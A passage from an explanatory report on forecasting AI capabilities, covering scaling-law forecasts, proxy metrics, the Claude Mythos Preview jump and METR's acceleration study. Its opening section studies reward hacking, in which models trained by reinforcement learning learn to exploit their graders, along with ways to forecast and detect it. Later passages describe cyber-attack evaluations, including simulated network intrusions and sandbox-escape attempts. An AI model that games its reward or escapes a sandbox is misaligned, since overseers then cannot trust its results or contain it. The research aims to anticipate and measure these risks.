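With the rule fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight new training recipes on the larger model with an error of 11.3 per cent. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 per cent. The difference between the two errors reflects the randomness of the onset as much as the simulator's accuracy. Even a forecast based on the average of all ten runs of each recipe would have an error of roughly 12 per cent, so the simulator came close to the best score this test allows.

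The researchers also used the simulator to choose orders for the training problems that would delay hacking. In real runs, four such orders delayed its onset by an average of 97 per cent compared with four ordinary ones. Hacking tended to start earlier when easy problems came first, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped together later in training, when few honest answers could compete with the hacks.

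The simulator depends on real runs in which the exploit has already appeared and a detector has labelled it, so it can forecast when a known exploit will appear under a new recipe, but not the discovery of an unknown one. The choice of model may matter too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack its programming problems very slowly unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

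In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to forecast reward hacking over a shorter range, during training. The experiments used language models about the size of GPT-2, trained against a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings. Abahana compared a model's answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints, and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while an outside judge's score fell. A statistical model using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint predicted these changes with a ROC-AUC of 0.82.

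ROC-AUC measures how well a forecast ranks cases by risk. It is the probability that the forecast gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that led to hacking than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The measure does not depend on how rare hacking is, so a forecast can score well and still raise many false alarms. In Abahana's test, 6.6 per cent of cases were hacks. The reported rates imply that the forecast caught 30 of 38 hacks and raised 150 false alarms among the other 538 cases.

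Even this may overstate the warning. Abahana split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs could appear in both the fitting data and the test. Chance variation in the scores could also make the forecast look better than it is. If an answer happens to get an unusually high score from the judge and an unusually low one from the reward model, the next answer's scores will probably both be closer to average. The judge's score then falls and the reward model's rises, which counts as hacking. The reverse pattern was nearly as common in the most aggressive training set-up (30 cases against 37), so much of what the forecast predicted may have been noise.

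### Gradual changes before the switch

An exploit, like the rare successes on arithmetic tests, can become much more common while still being too rare for an ordinary test to detect. EleutherAI has tried to estimate such low rates without sampling vast numbers of answers. It starts the model's reasoning with a passage that makes an exploit more likely, then adjusts the estimate for how unlikely the model was to write that passage itself.

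Early in training, these estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend separated the exploits that later emerged from those that did not, with a perfect AUC. EleutherAI cautions that its prediction task may not reflect real conditions and that the method still needs testing in reinforcement learning runs.

Some proposed signals arrive too late to help. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward between answers peaked within two steps of the point where hacking took off. The peak comes this late because, if a share p of the answers contain the rewarded word, the variance is p(1 - p), which is largest when half the answers already contain the exploit.

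Signals inside the model might appear earlier. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a learned precursor that develops before visible hacking and proposes it as a possible warning sign. Detection methods are weaker for exploits that nobody has thought to look for. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked and trusted. Each detector they reported scored below 0.6 on at least one task (guessing scores 0.5), and none was best on every task.

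## Predicting a large model's test scores from smaller models

Developers have more practice forecasting a model's abilities than forecasting whether it will hack its reward. Before an expensive training run, they can train much smaller models in the same way and extrapolate from the results. This works well for the loss, but test scores are harder to forecast, partly because of the marking rules discussed earlier. Better marking would remove only some of the difficulty.

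### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to the smaller models' losses, with a floor below which loss cannot fall. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run.

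OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. When OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems, the result followed an approximate power law:

-(average log pass rate) = α·C^(-k)

Here C is computing power, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. In an invented example, k is 0.2 and a model with a thousandth of the full-sized model's computing power has a typical pass rate (geometric mean) of 10 per cent. The formula then gives the full-sized model a typical pass rate of 56 per cent.

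The smaller models in this forecast used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

An accurate forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate does not determine the ordinary test score, which is the average pass rate itself. A model that passes each of two problems 10 per cent of the time has an average pass rate of 10 per cent. A model that passes one of them 1 per cent of the time and the other every time has the same average logarithm, but its average pass rate is about 50 per cent.

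The method also requires that the small models sometimes succeed. Like PassUntil, it needs enough attempts to measure low pass rates, and OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It therefore gives no forecast for problems that the small models never solve, where a warning would be most useful.

### A trend that reversed

OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. In this task, the model reads about a bet and must judge whether it was worth taking, given the odds. For example, if someone accepts a 90 per cent chance of losing £100 in return for a 10 per cent chance of winning £5, and happens to win, the right answer is that the bet was still a mistake.

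*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In all of them, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could give the right answers by looking only at the outcome. In the test questions, the outcome doesn't match the odds.

The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected tasks on which larger models did worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast extrapolated from earlier models would have been wrong even about the direction of the change.

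One possible explanation is that the weakest models could not learn either rule, somewhat stronger ones learned to go by the outcome, and GPT-4 could work out the value of the bet. If so, scores fell because models were getting better at following the examples. A forecaster could not have predicted from the scores alone that stronger models would eventually use a better rule.

### Two steps from computing power to a score

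For Llama 3, a family of open models, Meta split the forecast in two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Predict the loss on the correct answers to a test from the computing power used in training.
2. Convert that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

The first step used small models trained with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 arithmetic operations. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3.8 × 10^25, 3,800 times as many as the largest of these runs. For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained on different data and split text into tokens differently. On the ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, the forecast for the largest model was only slightly too low.

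This is a good result over a large range, though the second step was easier than the first. The largest Llama 2 model was trained with about a fiftieth of the computing power used for the new model, so Meta already had accuracy scores from fairly strong models. A developer whose models all still score at chance level has no such scores to fit the curve to. The four tests on which Du and colleagues found a threshold would pose this problem.

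The S-shaped curve also makes some forecasts much more sensitive to error than others. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test is given by this invented formula, where x is the loss on the correct answer:

accuracy = 25 + 75/(1 + e^(20(x - 1)))

If the first step predicts a loss that is 0.05 too high, the consequences depend on where the model is on the curve:

| Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
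|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.25 | 25.2% | 25.5% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 62.5% | 79.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The error hardly affects the forecast on the flat parts of the curve, but makes it 17 points too low in the steep middle. Slightly underestimating how fast the loss falls would be enough to cause a first-step error of this size. Over a 3,800-fold increase in computing power, it would happen if the forecaster estimated that the loss falls by 0.100 for each tenfold increase when it actually falls by 0.114.

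The same error also affects the predicted timing of a gain. If the loss falls by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in computing power, a forecast that is 0.05 too high puts the rise in accuracy at roughly three times the computing power at which it will happen. A developer might therefore correctly predict an ability but expect it one model too late.

On the ARC Challenge, a moderate error in the predicted loss has little effect on the predicted score of a strong model, because strong models are close to the top of the curve. After fine-tuning, the largest Llama 3 model scored 96.9 per cent and the version with 70 billion parameters scored 94.8 per cent. Meta shows its forecast for this benchmark only, so the result does not establish how well the method works in general.

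Meta's small runs also provide evidence about how much small changes in training matter. At each computing budget, Meta varied the balance between model size and the amount of training text to find the one that gave the lowest loss. The loss curve around this best balance became flatter as the budget grew, so Meta concluded that small changes in the balance would have fairly little effect on the largest model's performance. A small change in a design choice can therefore have little effect on loss, even when a small change in loss has a large effect on accuracy on a particular test.

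### The probability of the wrong options

In a multiple-choice test, a forecast of the probability of the right answer is not enough, because the score also depends on the wrong options. An invented question shows what can happen as models grow:

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options together | Right option's share of the four | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | right |
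| Medium | 10% | 15% | 5% | 33% | wrong |
| Large | 40% | 10% | 10% | 67% | right |

The percentages do not add up to 100 because the model also gives some probability to text other than the options. The probability of the right option rises at every step, but the answer changes from right to wrong and back to right. Larger models are better at recognising plausible answers in general, which can raise the probability of a tempting wrong option as well as that of the right one.

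Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters. They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score tracked the computing power used to train the model at each stage of the marking.

On the ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90 per cent of the questions. The right option's share of the probability given to all the options had a correlation that high for only 40 per cent of the questions. Converting this share into a right-or-wrong score weakened the relationship further. The pattern was the same on the other benchmarks.

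Using the Brier score, a continuous measure with no cutoff, did not restore the lost correlation. The earlier paper on emergent abilities, by the same lead author, recommended forecasting with continuous measures. This result limits that advice, because a continuous measure can still depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

These correlations with computing power describe single questions, and an average over thousands of questions can be much steadier. They also don't measure forecast error, so the drop from 90 to 40 per cent does not show how far off a prediction would be. The study does identify a quantity that forecasts have been missing, the probability a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters may be able to find scaling laws for this probability as well as for the probability of the right answer.

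This problem only affects tests with a fixed list of answers. OpenAI did not face it when forecasting how often a model's computer programs would pass, because each program was graded without comparing it with particular wrong programs.

### Different trends within one test

An average can stay flat while the results on different questions move in opposite directions. Suppose half the questions on a four-option test are easy and half are hard. As the models get larger, accuracy falls from 40 to 30 per cent on the easy questions and rises from 10 to 20 per cent on the hard ones. The overall score stays at 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. If the trend on the easy questions then reverses, as it did on Hindsight Neglect, both groups improve. Accuracies of 60 per cent on the easy questions and 30 per cent on the hard ones would give an overall score of 45 per cent.

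The average does not show that the models were changing before this rise, but separate graphs for the two groups would. Those graphs would not by themselves show when the decline on the easy questions would end, so a forecaster would still need to model both curves, including the turning point.

Whole tests also differ, with scores on some improving steadily with scale and scores on others levelling off or getting worse. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lourie and colleagues (2025) examined published attempts to fit scaling laws to test performance and found that only a minority extrapolated reliably. The successes with GPT-4 and Llama 3 are therefore a poor guide to how scores on any given test will change with scale.

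### Bringing the rise forward

A forecaster can sometimes use fine-tuning to make an ability appear in models that would normally lack it. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that after fine-tuning on a task, weaker models begin to score above chance, and that with more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models do. By measuring how this threshold shifts with the amount of data, a forecaster can estimate how capable a model must be to score above chance without fine-tuning.

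In a hypothetical example, models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples start to improve at one unit of computing power, and models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples start to improve at two. A forecaster fits a curve to results like these and extends it to estimate when models without fine-tuning will start to improve, which might be at four units. The small models score at chance level without fine-tuning, so those scores alone could not have supported this forecast.

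Snell and colleagues' forecasts covered up to four times more computing power, far less than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast, but they apply to a harder case, in which ordinary scores have not yet begun to rise. The method needs suitable training examples. For a dangerous ability, this would mean training models to do the dangerous task, which creates its own risk.

### Forecasts from an expert's solution

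Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts an expert's solution to a problem, rather than whether it can solve the problem itself. The expert is either a person or a stronger model. At every token of the solution, they compare the model's predictions with what the expert wrote next. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices. A model that cannot yet find a solution may still give high probability to the crucial steps when given the work leading up to them.

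They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for example by giving more weight to rare words. This produced 80 candidate signals, which they call proxy metrics. Calculating them takes little computation because the model does not have to write any answers.

To test the signals as forecasts, the researchers used checkpoints from one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used results from the first 80,000 steps to predict scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. For each test, they chose the signal that extrapolated best within those early steps.

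The average error was 2.4 percentage points. Forecasts based on the loss on general web text were off by 5.9 points, and those based on computing power by 5.5. The advantage was uneven, however. The proxy metric gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests:

| Test | Error with proxy metric (points) | Error with loss (points) | Error with computing power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
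| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the error of a single forecast of one final score, so both the near-perfect results and the large misses may be partly due to luck. Patel and colleagues describe their method as comparable to the alternatives even where another method did better, but the figures for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA do not support this.

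All ten tests are multiple-choice, and none is among the hard reasoning tests used elsewhere in the study. On six of those hard reasoning tests, the researchers showed that the proxy metrics followed smooth curves over about a fourfold range, but they did not forecast accuracy. They acknowledge that their results come from one model size, so the 18-fold range does not show that a small model can predict a large one.

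The study does show that loss is a weak basis for comparing models trained differently. Across 18 reasoning models from six families, loss on web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with scores on the hard tests. A combination of proxy metrics reached 0.81, even on tests the researchers had not used to choose it. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, but all their models were trained on the same mixture of text.

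### A neural network that forecasts scores

Another way to deal with the variety of scaling curves is to train a model to forecast test scores without choosing a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with a small neural network, NeuNeu. It learned from 144 training runs of open models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each with results on 66 tasks. Lourie was also one of the researchers.

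NeuNeu forecasts a model's scores for the rest of a training run, using its scores from the first 20 per cent and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. On runs outside NeuNeu's training data, its average error was 1.99 percentage points. A standard S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

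The test runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. The standard formula's error was about four times as high on these unfamiliar models as on new random seeds of familiar ones. NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks it had not been trained on.

Most of the improvement came from learning directly from past score curves. Hu and colleagues attribute only about 10 per cent of it to the token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the scores did not improve the predictions, which fits the earlier evidence that averaging hides changes on individual tokens. But the small contribution of the token probabilities suggests that they, too, are of limited use for predicting test scores.

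A low average error does not show that a method can forecast sudden gains. If a forecast missed a 50-point jump on one task and was wrong by 1.25 points on each of the other 65, its average error would be only 1.99 points. For safety, the one missed task could matter more than all the others. Forecasters who want to predict jumps should therefore also report the largest errors and the errors on tasks where early scores were at chance level.

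NeuNeu gives a range with each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain 80 per cent of the actual scores, and they contained 77.6 per cent. The ranges are useful because a wide one can give a developer reason to test more often. NeuNeu was also right 76.6 per cent of the time about which of two runs would end with the better score, compared with 63.7 per cent for the standard formula.

### How high a score a given budget allows

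Most of the forecasts so far are for models before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but developers release models after this later training. It can make two models that were initially trained with the same computing power perform very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated an upper limit instead of a typical score. For each level of computing power, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of the finished models do not exceed.

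They fitted an S-shaped curve to this limit, using the scores of thousands of open models on six tests. To check whether the limit held over time, they divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models at or below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent.

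That is less precise than it sounds. The limit is meant to hold for 98 per cent of new models, so if only 96 per cent stay below it, twice as many exceed it as intended. The measure also leaves out how far they exceed it. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six tests, compared with 3.6 points for a single limit that did not vary with computing power.

The researchers checked the curve only at levels of computing power found in both periods. Their check therefore shows whether later models follow the same relationship, but not whether the relationship extends to larger models. Forecasting a new frontier model's scores would require both to be true.

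The limit on hard mathematics kept rising over time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3 to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest releases in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Some of these gains may come from training newer models of the same size on more text. But the limit on mathematics also rose between periods for models that used the same amount of computing power, mainly among those that used the most.

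A forecast of mathematics scores fitted to the earlier models would therefore have been too low, even if its estimate of computing power had been right. Forecasts based on release dates include the effect of such improvements in method, but cannot separate it from the effect of growth in computing power.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems without a matching improvement in its loss on ordinary text. A scaling law for initial training therefore leaves out this part of the model's final performance.

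The omission mattered less for GPT-4. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between finished models and those that have had only initial training now depends on the task. Models with only initial training score close to the upper limit for finished models on MMLU-Pro, but well below it on hard mathematics and instruction following.

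To forecast this stage separately, Khatri and colleagues in 2025 fitted S-shaped curves to scores during reinforcement learning and used them to predict the results of longer training. A curve of this kind has the form:

score = R0 + (A - R0)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the computing power at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The ceiling is a useful addition because it lets researchers distinguish a method that learns quickly from one that ends up better.

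The ceiling is also hard to estimate early. Take two invented runs that both start from zero with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60 and reaches half of it at 10 units of computing power. The second has a ceiling of 90 and reaches half of it at 16:

| Computing power | Score with ceiling of 60 | Score with ceiling of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 54.5 | 77.6 |

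Up to 4 units, the scores differ by less than one point, which ordinary noise could easily hide. By 100 units, they differ by 23 points. A forecaster can't tell from the data which ceiling is right until the run has gone far enough for the curve to bend clearly.

A run that has not started to improve is even harder to forecast. While the success rate on Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles was still flat, many different curves would have fitted it, including one that never rose, which is what happened on their harder puzzles.

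Proxy metrics might help here, since they can change while a model still fails. Patel and colleagues tracked them through the later training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning version of the same open model, on five hard tests. They extrapolated the metrics to nearly twice the training computation, with an average error of 3.8 per cent of each metric's range. Across the checkpoints, the metrics' rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.84. This was again one model, and the researchers forecast the metrics, not when the model would start to solve a problem.

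## Claude Mythos Preview: a frontier model that landed above the trend

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that scored well above the trend of its earlier models. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners, who were to use the model to defend important software.

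A new frontier model differs from its predecessor in many ways, and outsiders learn about few of them. This made it hard to tell whether Mythos Preview was one unusually strong model or the start of faster progress.

Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, so Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version before opening it to wide internal use on 24 February.

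### A line through many benchmarks

No single test can compare weak models with strong ones, because the weak ones all fail it or the strong ones all pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In a standard form, it assumes that

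expected score = 1/(1 + e^(-k(c - d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Capability and difficulty share one scale, so researchers can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

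Anthropic built its own version, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Most of these benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its capability score uncertain, and Anthropic reports large error bars for it. With k = 1, raising a model's capability from d to d + 1 lifts its expected benchmark score from 50 to 73 per cent. Raising it from d + 4 to d + 5 lifts the benchmark score only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

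To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted the AECI against time for the models that had set a new high. It fitted one straight line up to a chosen model and another from there on, then divided the second slope by the first. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

A single strong model can produce a range as wide as this. Suppose that scores rise by 1 point a month and the latest model lands 5 points above the line. If the second line simply joins the breakpoint to the latest model, the ratios are:

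| Breakpoint | Rise since then | Slope per month | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months earlier | 7 points | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 months earlier | 9 points | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 months earlier | 11 points | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The underlying rate of progress is constant in this example. The ratio is high because the second line spreads a one-off gain over a short period, and a shorter period would make it higher. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

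Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to test how stable the result was. The trend still bent upward, but the size of the bend varied significantly. The company then refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether earlier models had also looked like breaks in the trend when they first appeared. If every new model does, one more apparent break is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

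### Seven months ahead on cyber tests

The clearest gains were in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index. Mythos Preview reached its score on this index about 7 months earlier than expected from the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was probably above the trend as well, at about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

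Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal. According to Epoch, this was because scores on several of the benchmarks were close to the maximum and some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received in April was much stronger than that checkpoint. Testing one checkpoint can therefore seriously understate the capabilities of a later model from the same project.

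The cyber index mostly measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic tested this skill in 250 trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. However, almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, so the trials provide much less evidence than 250 independent ones would. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

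Epoch found less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on them. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

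The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks cyber progress by how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete doubles, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Its 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a period in which AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and new models then exceeded even the faster trend. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one, so how far a model lies above the trend depends heavily on when the forecaster last updated the estimate.

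### The 32-step attack

One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. A small improvement at every step could be enough to turn getting halfway into sometimes finishing, as the earlier arithmetic of long answers shows.

If every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is p^32. A finishing rate of 30 per cent then requires p = 0.963, and a rate of 60 per cent requires p = 0.984. The average number of steps completed before the first failure is

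p + p² + ... + p^32 = p(1 - p^32)/(1 - p)

For this to equal 16, as it did for Opus 4.6, p must be about 0.953. The results would then compare as follows:

| Model | Success per step | Average steps completed | Share of attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.953 | 16 | 22% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.963 | 18 | 30% |
| Later checkpoint | 0.984 | 25 | 60% |

On this account, Mythos Preview was only one percentage point more reliable per step than Opus 4.6, so there was no jump between them. But the account also implies that Opus 4.6 should have finished about one attempt in five. According to Anthropic's system card, outside testers found that no frontier model before Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which appears to be the same exercise. A model with a 22 per cent chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9 per cent of the time,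 so the testers' finding casts doubt on the equal-steps assumption but does not refute it.

A different assumption fits the results just as well. Suppose that 31 of the steps always succeed and only the 17th is hard. A model that never gets past the 17th step always stops after 16, while a model that gets past it in 30 per cent of attempts finishes 3 times in 10. In this case the two models differ in only one ability, which the first lacks entirely.

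There are other reasons to doubt that the steps are independent. A discovery or mistake early in an attempt can affect many later steps, so failures may cluster, as errors do in long additions. A model could then finish 30 per cent of the time even if its average success rate per step were below 0.963. An agent may also be able to retry a failed step until it runs out of tokens. Outside testers of an early version of Mythos Preview found that its cyber performance kept improving up to the token limit they used.

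Ten attempts are also too few to measure the change precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Measuring the success rate at each step over many more attempts would show whether the improvement was spread across the attack or confined to a few steps.

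The networks in these tests are also easier to attack than well-defended ones. The outside testers said the networks in their exercises had no active defences and little monitoring. They also reported that the early version failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). Epoch reports that the April version later became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

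### What could have raised the score

Size could explain much of the gain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) classes Mythos, a new family of models, as Anthropic's largest, above Opus. If size accounts for most of the gain, later Opus models should score below Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 did on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, where Epoch lists scores of 16.6 per cent for Opus 4.8, 29.2 for Mythos Preview and 36.7 for its successor, Mythos 5. However, Anthropic may also have trained the two families differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

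Better training for work as an agent could have raised scores on long tasks in particular. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined an earlier acceleration, which began when developers started to use more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. One index, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this was because developers had not focused their training on such restricted conditions.

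The software that runs a model as an agent, called a scaffold, can matter as much as the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, models rewrite a program to make it run faster. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with no change to its weights. Comparing two models on a single scaffold can therefore make the older one seem to lack an ability that it would show with a different scaffold.

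AI systems may also have helped to build the new model, but Anthropic argues that they did not contribute much. It says its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the researchers involved, who attributed the advances it could identify to human work without significant help from AI. Anthropic withheld the details from the public.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity, and their answers averaged about fourfold. It estimates that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold. If pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 30 per cent. This help could only affect Mythos Preview's successors, because the AI systems that could have helped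 to build Mythos Preview itself were older and weaker.

Measurement noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model was above the trend on Anthropic's index, Epoch's cyber index and AISI's tests. But these are not three independent results, because Epoch's index includes AISI's simulated attacks and one of Anthropic's benchmarks.

### One jump or a steeper trend

Whatever the cause, a forecaster needs to know what happens next. Suppose again that scores normally rise by 1 point a month and a new model lands 5 points above the line. The gap between later models and the old line depends on what kind of change it was:

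| Months later | One exceptional model | Lasting jump | Trend twice as steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |

In April, the evidence was consistent with all three columns. After a lasting jump, a forecaster can keep the old rate and move the trend line up, but if the trend has become steeper, forecasts that use the old rate get worse with every release.

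The lower score of Opus 4.8 only weakly supports the first column, because the model comes from a smaller family and may not show how fast the company's best models are improving. Anthropic's trend line leaves out any model that does not set a new high. Mythos 5, released in June, is more informative. Epoch describes it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, which fits a lasting jump better than a return to the old trend, though two months is too short to measure a new slope.

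### METR's study inside Anthropic

The best later evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

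Their main measurement is the slope of the AECI, which had been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. The choice of method therefore matters more than the formal interval suggests, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

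METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Size could still explain Mythos Preview's own jump, since a company can put steadily growing resources into one especially large model. METR estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026, but it is very uncertain about this figure and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because AI could have contributed little to that model and more to its successors.

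Staff reports are consistent with this but hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the average self-reported productivity gain with the best internal model at about twelvefold, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not translate directly into faster company progress. Under the fixed-power assumption used above, a twelvefold gain would speed up progress by about 60 per cent, less than METR's central estimate.

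Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

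### What the unreleased models add

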